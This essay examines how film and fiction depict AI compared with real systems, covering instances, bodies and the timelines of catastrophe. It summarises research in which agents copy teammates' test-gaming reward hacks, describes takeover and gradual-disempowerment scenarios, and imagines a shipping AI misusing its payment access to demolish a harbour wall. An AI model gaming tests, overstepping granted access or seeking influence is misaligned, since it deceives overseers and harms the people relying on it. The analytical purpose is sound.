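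The test is too strict, because many plainly good lives fail it. A year in which someone raises a healthy child and has friends to dinner would make a dull novel, but few people would give it up for the life of Zakalwe. If most happy lives would fail, a future's failure is only weak evidence that people would be unhappy in it. Chess also supports the optimists. Computers have been better at it than any person for decades, and people still play and care who wins.

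But chess players never needed their moves to be useful, while many people want to be needed. That part of the difficulty doesn't depend on fiction or on superintelligence. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast episode, mentioned a friend who still preferred talking to him about her problems over talking to an AI, though she had told him this wasn't true of all her friends.

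## Why is a fictional AI usually one character?

Greenberg's friend was comparing one person with one AI, but the AI could have been holding a hundred thousand other conversations while she typed. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. A company can load the same weights onto thousands of computers, and each running copy is called an instance. One instance may be helping a student with an essay while another checks invoices, and neither has any record of the other unless somebody connects them.

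Fiction seldom shows anything like this. HAL has one name, one voice and one memory, which Bowman takes apart piece by piece. Even Skynet, which runs on computers everywhere, behaves like a single enemy with a single plan. The humanlike AIs in the Japanese survey scored almost zero for acting as a group.

### One voice to follow

Audiences get to know a character by comparing its current actions with its earlier ones. HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship is chilling partly because HAL was courteous earlier, when it played chess with Poole. If a different instance of HAL, with no memory of the game, had refused, viewers would not feel betrayed. Bowman would also have no single character to argue with, because persuading one instance would not change the others.

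The novelist Ann Leckie found it hard to give up the single character when writing *Ancillary Justice* (2013). Its narrator is the AI of a warship, *Justice of Toren*, which also controls thousands of human bodies called ancillaries. In Lightspeed's *Ann Leckie*, she recalls that she had the basic plot but was afraid to write it, so she first wrote a different novel in the same setting. She told Orbit Books that readers would struggle to find the main thread if she described everything the bodies were doing. If she followed only one body, it would seem more separate from the ship than it was. She eventually decided to state clearly where the action was whenever the narration moved to another body.

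The plot also helps, because a single ancillary, Breq, survives the ship's deliberate destruction and seeks revenge. One of the book's two strands therefore follows one person with one body.

The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, has hundreds of cloned bodies. In *Ancillary Interview*, Liptak describes how they have split into factions that fight for control. This split gives Leckie her conflict and shows that copies of one mind can become enemies. The ship's bodies stay united because they constantly share thoughts and sensations. In File 770's *Ann Leckie Chats About Character Development, and Sufficiently Advanced Technology*, Leckie admits that this link is harder to justify than the surgery that turns a person into an ancillary. AI developers can easily copy a real model, but its instances share only what somebody arranges for them to share, such as a file of notes.

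### Samantha's other conversations

The film *Her* doesn't reveal the other instances of its AI heroine, Samantha, until near the end. Thomas points out in *All Talk* that most of what happens on screen is talk, much of it between Theodore and Samantha. She has no body, so the audience knows her almost entirely by her voice. Spike Jonze, who wrote and directed the film, shot it with Samantha Morton in the role, then had Scarlett Johansson re-record the part because he felt Morton's performance wasn't what the character needed.

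Then Theodore learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. For a moment the film is about a system that is intimate with thousands of people at once. But Jonze insists that it is an old-fashioned love story, according to GBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013), and Theodore reacts as a man would to an infidelity. Viewers never meet any of the 641. If Samantha were giving them all the same bad advice about their marriages, neither they nor the audience could notice.

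Samantha is also more unified than current chatbots. She can tell Theodore how many other people she is talking to because she remembers all her conversations as one person. If he asked a typical chatbot in 2026 the same question, the instance answering him would have no way of knowing.

### What a model's name refers to

| | HAL in *2001* | A widely used AI model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One on the ship | Very many instances at once |
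| Memory | Continuous | Often separate for each user or task |
| Lifespan | The whole mission | A newer version may replace it within months |
| Colleagues | Five astronauts | People, ordinary software and other AI agents |

One product can also contain several instances. By August 2025, Grok 4 Heavy was running multiple agents in parallel on the same task (Epoch AI, *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, 2025), though the user dealt with one product under one name.

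Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, is the AI. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates: the weights, an instance, the collection of instances, the line of successive versions, the character they present, and the whole system with its tools and surroundings. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the view that a persona belongs to the model and appears in many instances. It compares this to a man called Chanda whose captors run several copies of him at once to get more code written. We would recognise each copy as Chanda. The main objection to this view is that simultaneous instances are not psychologically connected and can hold contradictory beliefs.

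Instances of the same model can also have contradictory jobs. According to an extract posted by skybrian, in *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told three instances of one model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. A person who tried to do all three jobs would seem confused, but each instance was doing what it had been asked. Meetings between agents may become common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) considers it plausible that contact between agents will exceed contact among people and between people and agents.

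### Copying a trained worker

Suppose the shipping company spends $10 million training an AI to negotiate with ports. That would be far too much to spend training one employee, but the company can run 10,000 instances of the AI, which brings the training cost down to $1,000 each. With enough computing power, they can all start on the same afternoon. Human negotiators would each need their own training. A film about one brilliant AI negotiator would leave out the copying, which is most of what makes the system powerful.

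The economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked through the consequences of copying in his non-fiction book *The Age of Em*. He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it, which he calls an em. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Employers would often copy whole teams together.

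Ems would do most of their work through "spurs", copies they make at the start of a working day that retire or end when it finishes. Hanson thinks ems would see a spur's end as something they chose not to remember rather than as a death. It would be hard to build a thriller around a heroine who is calm about deleting herself at the end of the day.

Hanson organises his book by subjects such as labour, cities and law, so he doesn't need a heroine. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) calls this a science approach rather than a science fiction one, though it expresses doubt that ems would be as rational as he expects. His method also shapes the future he describes, because he chooses some assumptions for being simple to analyse and usually supposes competitive markets with little regulation. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived,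 which looks wrong in 2026. His argument about the cost of training still applies to language models, because it depends only on copies being cheap.

### The same mistake in every copy

Copying an AI also copies its faults. Suppose the shipping company's AI misreads one customs form in 100, and a second checker independently misses one error in 100. Only one form in 10,000 will get through with a mistake. But if the checker is another instance of the same model and misreads exactly the same forms, the rate stays at one in 100.

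*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much agents built on the same model err together. Across 50 forecasting questions, the average correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each pair of *n* forecasters has a correlation of *r*, the group is worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. Ten of these agents were therefore worth about 1.4, and at the same correlation a million would be worth less than 1.5. When the ten agents traded in a market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

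This could mislead a careful organisation. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and review each other's work. If they all run on one language model, the apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". Buying models from several companies helps, but perhaps less than hoped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance.

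### How cheating spreads

Instances can also change each other's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked in. About four-fifths were instances of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions were not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be finished properly. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

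In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check usually marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
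| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The rows come from more than one experiment, but Vaid also changed one thing at a time. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, at 70% against 32%. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The tendency to cheat mostly stayed within the conversation where it began, although both instances had the same weights.

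Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code was labelled. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others did so 2% of the time. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread from a single agent.

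Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

These experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, there is no single answer to whether gpt-5.6-luna is honest. A story about one instance could follow an agent that works alone and obeys the rules, or one that copies its teammates, and either would mislead readers about the other instances. A writer could dramatise how cheating spreads, as writers have done with corrupt police stations, but the story would have to be mainly about the group.

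### Who is to blame, and what to switch off

A story with one AI character has an obvious culprit. In Vaid's teams, several parties contributed to the cheating. Somebody wrote a faulty test, an automatic check approved code that passed it, one agent exploited the test and others followed. The developers had also trained a model that was easily led. The sentence about acceptance caused much of the cheating, and deleting it is a good remedy, though it would make a weak climax for a story. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

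The convention also makes stopping an AI look like stopping one thing. Closing one instance ends only one conversation or task. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere, which is much closer to the off switch in films, but customers who have built their work around the model would lose it too. If the company has published the weights, other people can keep running the model even after the company withdraws it.

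Even withdrawing the agent that started a problem may be too late to stop it. In a network like Vaid's, its neighbours would already have written their own cheats for others to see. The technology site tbreak describes a similar difficulty in a Google DeepMind experiment. A method of faking proofs spread through a group of AI agents, and about a quarter of them audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to enforce the rules.

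### Is one character a fair simplification?

A screenwriter could reply that copies with the same weights are alike enough for one to represent them all. The forecasters who amounted to 1.4 independent minds are evidence for this, as is the consistency of Claude Opus 5.5. One character may even convey shared faults better than a crowd of robots with different personalities. If HAL is dangerous because of how its makers designed it, viewers can infer that every HAL is dangerous.

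This is a good defence when the instances face similar situations. It fails when their situations differ, since the same model cheated 7% of the time alone and 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted. It also ignores how many instances there are. A slight bias in one loan officer harms a few applicants, but the same bias in every instance could shut someone out of every bank that uses the model.

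*2001: A Space Odyssey* briefly includes a second computer identical to HAL, which is on Earth and never speaks in the film. Mission control tells the astronauts that this computer disagrees with HAL about whether a part is faulty. HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error, but the computer on Earth was right.

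## Why does AI on screen have a body and look threatening?

A novelist can write that a computer had grown suspicious, but a director needs something to put in front of the camera. HAL is a computer built into the walls of a ship, so Stanley Kubrick had very little to film. He photographed a lens with a red light in it and cut to the lens when HAL was talking or listening.

The shipping company's AI would be even harder to show on screen, because it acts only by sending messages, signing contracts and making payments. If it began buying up harbours for reasons of its own, the director could show a row of computer cabinets or a port manager reading an email, but neither would frighten an audience the way a robot on the quayside would.

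### Something to photograph

The cheapest robot to film is one that looks human. Chris Noessel, who compared films with manifestos about AI, also studied what AI looks like on screen in *Gendered AI*, a series of posts on his website, Sci-fi Interfaces. He points out that one line of dialogue can establish that a human-looking character is a robot, while any other kind of robot needs a costume, a puppet, prosthetic make-up or visual effects. Audiences also read emotion far better in people than in machines, and Noessel suspects that actors prefer to work with their own faces.

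In some plots, a robot has to pass for human, and Hermann notes that a human then has to play it. A real boy plays David, the robot child in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* who wants his human mother to love him. He looks no different from the other boys in the film, so viewers would pity him whatever the script said about how he was built.

Hermann also thinks audiences come to these films for spectacle, and she quotes Susan Sontag's 1965 remark that science fiction films offer the peculiar beauty of "wreaking havoc, making a mess". An AI that quietly empties a bank account offers little to show on screen. Only the visual effects have to be advanced, so Sonny, the computer-animated robot in *I, Robot* (2004), was state of the art in animation but not in robotics.

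The audience also has to know what to fear before anyone has time to explain it. In *I, Robot*, the robots' chests glow red when the central computer, VIKI, takes control of them. In the *Terminator* films, the skinless robots of the future war have human teeth, which they don't need because they don't eat. Real faults have no such visible signs, so an AI about to make a disastrous payment looks the same as one about to pay the electricity bill.

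Even AIs that start without a body tend to acquire one. VIKI fights through the household robots. Samantha, the voice in *Her*, finds a woman to stand in for her body for an evening. In *Terminator Salvation*, Skynet appears with the face of a scientist and explains that its human visitor will find this face easiest to process. The film-makers presumably chose the face to make Skynet easier for the audience to process too.

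### The bodies of 327 characters

Noessel sorted 327 AI characters from films and television series made between 1927 and 2018 by the kind of body they have.

| Kind of body | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from a human | Aida in *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* |
| Human in shape but plainly a robot | The Iron Giant |
| Mechanical robot | WALL-E |
| Animal-shaped robot | Muffit in *Battlestar Galactica* |
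| Vehicle | The talking car KITT |
| Part of a building | HAL |
| Personal computer | Edgar in *Electric Dreams* |
| Image on a screen or in a projection | Joi in *Blade Runner 2049* |
| No particular body | The Machine in *Person of Interest* |

Noessel looked for the explanations above because so many characters fell into the first group. Edgar is the only personal computer on the list. Only nine characters, or under 3%, have a recognisably male or female voice but no particular body. A chatbot with a voice would belong with those nine.

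The survey probably makes bodiless AI look rarer in films than it is, because it counts characters. A program that ranks job applicants in the background of a scene has no personality, so the survey would be unlikely to include it, but audiences would also be unlikely to remember it.

Noessel also rated how good or evil each AI seemed, from WALL-E at one end to Skynet at the other. He found a roughly even split between good, evil and neutral, with slightly more evil than good. He calls the ratings entirely subjective, but they would have to be very inaccurate for most screen AIs to be villains. Like the Japanese survey of mostly written fiction, his list suggests that the menacing robot is one type among several.

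Threatening robots may simply be the type of AI on screen that people remember. When Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars about AI stories, the scholars linked robots with words such as "disturbing" and "killing" more readily than with companions or carers, unless they were talking about healthcare robots. They cited *The Terminator* most often.

### Who the robots look like

Male AIs outnumber female ones by about two to one in Noessel's list. That is close to the ratio of male to female characters in a study of 1,000 scripts, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. The ratio rises to about five to one among AIs whose only sign of gender is a voice or a pronoun. For example, the robot R2-D2 in *Star Wars* communicates in beeps, but the other characters call it "he".

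The kind of body varies with gender too. Noessel found that AIs who pass for human are more often female, while those who are human in shape but plainly robots are more often male. Eight of the nine bodiless voices are female; the exception is JARVIS, the assistant in the *Iron Man* films. Male AIs are also more likely than female ones to be very good or very evil.

The plot explains some of this, since a film about a man who falls in love with an AI will usually make the AI a woman. But Noessel judged that in the overwhelming majority of cases the AI's gender could change without affecting the plot. Writers seem to have made these characters male out of habit, and choices made out of habit are no better as evidence than choices made to suit the story.

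The habit may have spread to real products, though. Companies gave assistants such as Siri and Alexa female personas, and Hermann thinks they did so to meet the expectations of developers and users.

Robots also tend to be played by white actors, as Cave and Dihal argued, and to have white casing. The household robots in *I, Robot* are white, and so are most of the shiny humanoids in AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a guide to bad pictures of AI. Hermann notes that newer series such as *Westworld* and *Humans* cast actors of various ethnic backgrounds as robots. She thinks this shows progress in the film industry but little about technology.

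### Robots in the news

The House of Lords committee's 2018 complaint about AI in popular culture was partly about bodies. The committee wrote that non-specialists would be forgiven for picturing AI as a humanoid robot "with or without murderous intentions". It objected to the robot as a picture of AI in general, but it took violent machines seriously. According to PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*, the same report warned that Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon was out of step with those of most other NATO countries. As the headline shows, coverage of the report still used the image of the robot.

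Editors have the same problem as film directors, because an article about software needs a picture. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher objects to photographs of robots above articles about language models, which involve no robots. The researcher doesn't much blame the journalists, since stock photo libraries offer little else.

Those libraries keep offering similar pictures partly because, as Vrabič Dežman (2025) argues in *Images of AI*, they and search engines promote what is already popular. The paper also argues that image generators then learn from these pictures. When Vrabič Dežman asked ChatGPT for a picture of artificial intelligence in January 2025, it produced a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain. An earlier test, described in *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, found humanoids in over 90% of the pictures of AI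 from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Popularity filters these images, even though no storyteller chose them.

Better Images of AI (2023), a non-profit project that creates and collects alternatives to robot pictures, objects that such pictures hide the people accountable for the technology. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application, and a newspaper illustrates the story with a robot at a desk. The robot appears to have made the decision, although people at the bank bought the software and chose the score an applicant needs. Google DeepMind has also commissioned artists to replace the "white robots" and "glowing blue brains", according to its *Visualising AI*.

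These critics may overestimate how often newspapers illustrate AI with robots. In six national German newspapers and magazines, robots made up 16% of the things shown in pictures with articles about AI in 2019, and 7% in the year after ChatGPT appeared. People were the most common subject in both years, usually the people the article was about. The 668 pictures from the later year contained 67 robots, so at most about one picture in ten showed a robot, though nearly all the robots were humanoid.

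Other evidence is less reassuring. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to group pictures from a website that collects AI news. Robots were the most common type, and they became more common between 2015 and 2019. *Robots and Code* examines selected German articles from 2024 about the dangers of AI and describes a continuing trend of illustrating such dangers with robots, androids and code. Perhaps editors now use a screenshot for an article about ChatGPT and a robot for one about risk, which would make robots rarer in the news overall but tie them more closely to danger.

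Some educational films also borrow from the cinema. Hermann describes *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary about machine consciousness made with researchers in Cambridge. Between the interviews, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a scientist into letting it out of its cage. Hermann accepts that *Ex Machina* needs an actress because it is a drama, but asks what a film meant to inform people gains from a child. One answer is that the child might keep people watching to the end, but the film would still be showing them AI as a child who wants to escape.

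### "It has no body"

Pictures like these draw attention to machines that hit or shoot people, and away from software that does harm through accounts, code, money and persuasion, including the hidden manipulation that worries Hermann. For example, a program could affect an election by showing each voter a different misleading message, but a picture of this happening would only show someone looking at a phone.

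The same bias can make an AI seem safer because it has no arms or legs. Suppose the shipping AI decides that a harbour wall is in its way. It has access to the company's email account and permission to make payments. It could commission a survey, send it to the harbour authority with a persuasive letter, and hire a demolition firm. The demolition workers would have no reason to think they were working for anyone but the shipping company.

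The reassurance is partly true, since the harbour authority might refuse or a bank might query the payment. But these checks work only if someone notices something wrong, which is harder when each request looks like ordinary business.

A body has disadvantages too. A robot can be in only one place, has to recharge, and can't get through a locked steel door quietly. The shipping AI could write to a thousand ports on the same morning. A system's appearance doesn't show what it has access to, such as payment systems or the controls of a crane, or how quickly somebody could take that access away, and these are a better guide to how much damage it could do.

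### Humanoids for sale

Humanoid robots are no longer only fiction. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 22,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which attributes most of the growth to robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places.

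The number of humanoid robots shipped is uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Both are tiny compared with the number of computers and phones that run AI software.

Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots were for entertainment and performance or for research and producing training data. A further 19% were for serving and guiding the public, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% had industrial and commercial uses. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since a robot rented to dance in a shopping centre is also in commercial use.

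A good part of the demand for humanlike robots comes from customers who, like film-makers, want a humanlike body because people enjoy looking at one. AgiBot has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a Chinese theme park and 100 working as shopping guides, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), but its model for inspecting tablet computers in a factory moves on wheels. Other companies sell walking robots to car factories, so legs have practical uses too.

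Armed drones are a stronger objection, because they kill people. Ukraine built more than a million drones in 2024. People fly most of them by video link, but some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Physical violence by machines is therefore not confined to films. But most of these drones are small, cheap aircraft with propellers, so someone who expected a metal skeleton would be looking for the wrong thing.

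So a picture of a humanoid is fair above an article about AgiBot, as is a picture of a drone above one about the war in Ukraine, but neither belongs above an article about software that screens loan applications. The complaint about attention also still holds, because a robot's behaviour depends on the software that controls it. Thousands of robots that take updates from one company could all become dangerous on the same day without any change to their bodies.

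*I, Robot* gives its dangerous robots glowing chests, but it correctly shows that the danger comes from their software rather than their bodies. VIKI turns the new household robots against their owners by reprogramming them over a network link. The older robots could strangle someone just as easily, but VIKI can't reach their software, and they try to protect people.

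## How does plot change the speed of an AI catastrophe?

In *I, Robot*, VIKI takes over Chicago and loses control of it within hours. In *Terminator 2*, the American military puts Skynet in charge of its defences on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns quickly, becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. A soldier in the first film says Skynet decided humanity's fate in a microsecond, but it then fights the survivors for 32 years and loses.

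Plot compresses years of AI development into a single moment of awakening, then lengthens the crisis that follows so that people have time to fight back.

Terminator 2 only briefly describes the years leading up to its catastrophe. A robot from the future explains that Cyberdyne, the company behind Skynet, will become the military's largest supplier of computers within three years. Its computers will fly bombers perfectly without crews, and Congress will fund Skynet. This is a believable account of how people might give up control, because the computers keep doing the job well. But a funding bill doesn't frighten an audience, so the film mentions it in a few words and then gives the exact minute when the danger starts.

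Real AI has had no single moment like 2:14 a.m., when Skynet becomes self-aware in Terminator 2. Developers release one version after another, and abilities such as writing software have improved unevenly over several years. A company could record when a model first passed a particular test, but a slightly harder test would give a different date.

A fictional crisis has to last long enough for the heroes to make mistakes. Their first plan usually fails, they learn from it, and a later plan works. A thriller can hardly do without this trial and error, but Bostrom argued in 2002 that it is useless against disasters that could end humanity, because nobody gets to learn from the first one. Writers therefore avoid catastrophes that are over before anyone notices, like the sudden extinction Bostrom described, as well as those too slow to show in a scene.

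### A decline without a date

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, described a slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to make it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. But reported crime is easier to measure than safety, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. At first, people will notice and correct measures that stop tracking what they care about, but later the systems will be too complicated to correct. An automated police force might then keep reported crime low by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

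Christiano thinks there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while. Some might vaguely sense trouble and demand reform without knowing what to reform. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI set out to take it. On its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to listen to voters. Voters could object, but companies that profited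 from AI would have more and more money to spend on changing voters' minds.

The usual signs of trouble might also be missing. In one simple model in the paper, wages rise for years as AI takes over tasks, so workers who judged the situation by their pay would be reassured. Wages then collapse before AI has taken over all the tasks.

In the shipping company's case, the AI might gain control of trade through thousands of sensible contracts. Suppose going back to human planners would cost a week's trade in the first year, and the cost rises by half every year. By the eleventh year it would be more than a year's trade. At some point in between, going back would have stopped being realistic, but the managers might never agree on when. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they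 will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want them to.

Disasters can also build up from several causes that each look minor. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) criticizes research on human extinction for concentrating on single events with a direct path to disaster. It treats risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability and exposure. A fault in the shipping AI would be a hazard. Ports that had dismissed everyone able to do its job would be vulnerable, and the number of ports using it would be the exposure. If vulnerability and exposure both doubled, the same fault would pose four times the risk. Films put nearly all the danger into the hazard, since only the hazard can be a villain.

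*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these slow accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, governments might have time to tax AI profits differently or restore some human control. Kulveit and colleagues also don't show how strong each of the pressures they describe would be, so their argument makes the slow path plausible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

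A slow path can also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual weakening until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. In the second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them get it. Then a war or a natural disaster makes a few systems fail, the failures spread, and people can no longer recover. He also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. That would make an excellent scene, but the leaders would have lost control long before they gave the order.

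### Over within days

People who expect a sudden takeover think AI could improve too fast for institutions to respond. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes his three speeds for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In his model, the rate of growth in intelligence equals the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard it is to improve.

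Suppose the AI does the work of improving itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If improvement stays equally hard, intelligence will grow exponentially. If improvement gets harder at the same rate as the AI gets smarter, the two effects cancel out and intelligence will grow linearly. Even exponential growth need not be sudden. Ten doublings multiply an ability by about 1,000, but they take ten weeks if each doubling takes a week and ten years if each takes a year. To expect a fast rise, we therefore need reason to think that the doublings will be very short, as well as that the AI can improve itself.

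*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which argues against a fast takeoff, explains that speed matters because no existing institution would have time to hold the AI back if the takeoff took days or hours.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the fast case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online material, they argue, like Muehlhauser, that a superintelligence would give a band of heroes no chance to stop it. They don't expect weaker AIs to provide a clear warning either, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an ape a tenth of the way to being human does not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

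A review on Lawfare, a website about law and security, calls the book's central thesis unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The last question matters most for timing. During years of weaker AIs, people could learn from accidents or develop better defences, and they would then be more prepared for the first superhuman AI.

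An AI catastrophe could also unfold at an intermediate speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will bring major challenges far faster than institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for long deliberation. A crisis lasting several months would suit a film well, but in a realistic version it might end before a legislature held its first hearing.

### Three timelines

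| | *Terminator 2* | A slow account | A fast account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up | Three years of military contracts, covered in a few lines | Gradual, with no set length, while many people get richer | Weaker AIs behave oddly and people explain it away |
| Clear warning | A time traveller gives the date | Perhaps none | Perhaps none |
| Time to respond | Years before the attack, then 32 years of war | Plenty at first, but acting gets harder | Days at most |
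| Result | People win the war | People can't undo the change | Everyone dies |

Time travel gives the people in *Terminator 2* a better warning than people get in either of the other accounts. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film, Sarah Connor is in a psychiatric ward, waiting for a nuclear war due in August 1997. Her doctors don't believe her, but the audience knows she is right. Real warnings about AI come from people who might be wrong and who disagree about the date.

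The three accounts also call for different preparations. A resistance movement might help against Skynet, but in the fast account everyone would die before they could join one. In the slow account, people could still vote or go on strike at first, but they would struggle to know what to demand.

### Waiting for the signal

Writers usually include warning signs that turn out to matter. When HAL wrongly reports a fault in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, viewers can assume the error is important because the film would not spend so long on an ordinary mistake. Real software often makes mistakes. If 90% of dangerous systems and 85% of safe ones behaved oddly during testing, a dangerous system would be only about 1.06 times as likely as a safe one to behave oddly, so odd behaviour would be weak evidence of danger. Engineers would need to find out why a system behaved oddly, which is rarely as quick as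 in a film.

An audience used to such signs may expect a warning shot, a smaller disaster that alerts people in time to prevent a larger one. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, such an event would work only if it were sudden, shocking and unexpected, and if people blamed AI for it and wanted less AI as a result.

Few possible disasters meet all these conditions. A pandemic engineered with an AI's help would be shocking, but investigators might never trace it to AI, since they still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. People might also want more AI, to design vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to connect with AI, but the company selling the AI could reasonably point out that defenders need it too.

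Films have prepared people to find armed robots alarming, but according to the same analysis, the robots are arriving gradually. Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, and the press covers such assaults as defence industry news. Someone still waiting for armed robots to arrive might not notice that they are already in use.

The analysis concludes that there may be no warning shot that brings an adequate response. It also supports an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, so its writers have a reason to discourage waiting. But others have reached similar conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares recall people arguing, around 2010, that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response as a collective shrug. Christiano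 argues that the better people are at stopping small failures, the less likely they are to see a medium-sized one.

Films may have taught people to wait for a signal, but that is only a guess, and history could have taught them the same thing. Britain changed its outdated lifeboat rules after the *Titanic* sank. That warning worked because the disaster was sudden, the shortage of boats was obvious, and nearly everyone in the world was alive afterwards to learn from it. Waiting for an accident is a bad way to protect the first passengers, but it can protect later ones. It would fail completely against an AI takeover that left nobody alive to learn from it, or against a decline with no accident to prompt a response.

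A company that took the slow case seriously would need some other prompt to act. The shipping company could run its ports without the AI for one day each year and publish the delays. If the delays grew from two hours to two weeks, the managers would know they were losing the ability to operate without the AI, even though nothing had gone wrong.

### Music that sighs

Some stories avoid showing a slow catastrophe by starting after most of it has happened. In *WALL-E*, people have spent 700 years on a spaceship where machines do everything for them. The film skips nearly all of that time and builds to a fight between the captain and the autopilot for control.

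E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) shows much more of the decline. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. They gradually give up visiting the surface and begin to worship the Machine. Each person who works on it knows one part, and nobody understands the whole. The Central Committee announces the changes, but the narrator says the Committee is only giving way to pressures that nobody can trace, and that "no one confessed the Machine was out of hand."

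Forster keeps this readable by staying close to one woman, Vashti, and her small annoyances. When strange sighs begin to spoil her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint. Eventually she hears the sighs as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and a poetry machine that can no longer rhyme. A narrator can cover years of this in a paragraph, which is much harder to do on film.

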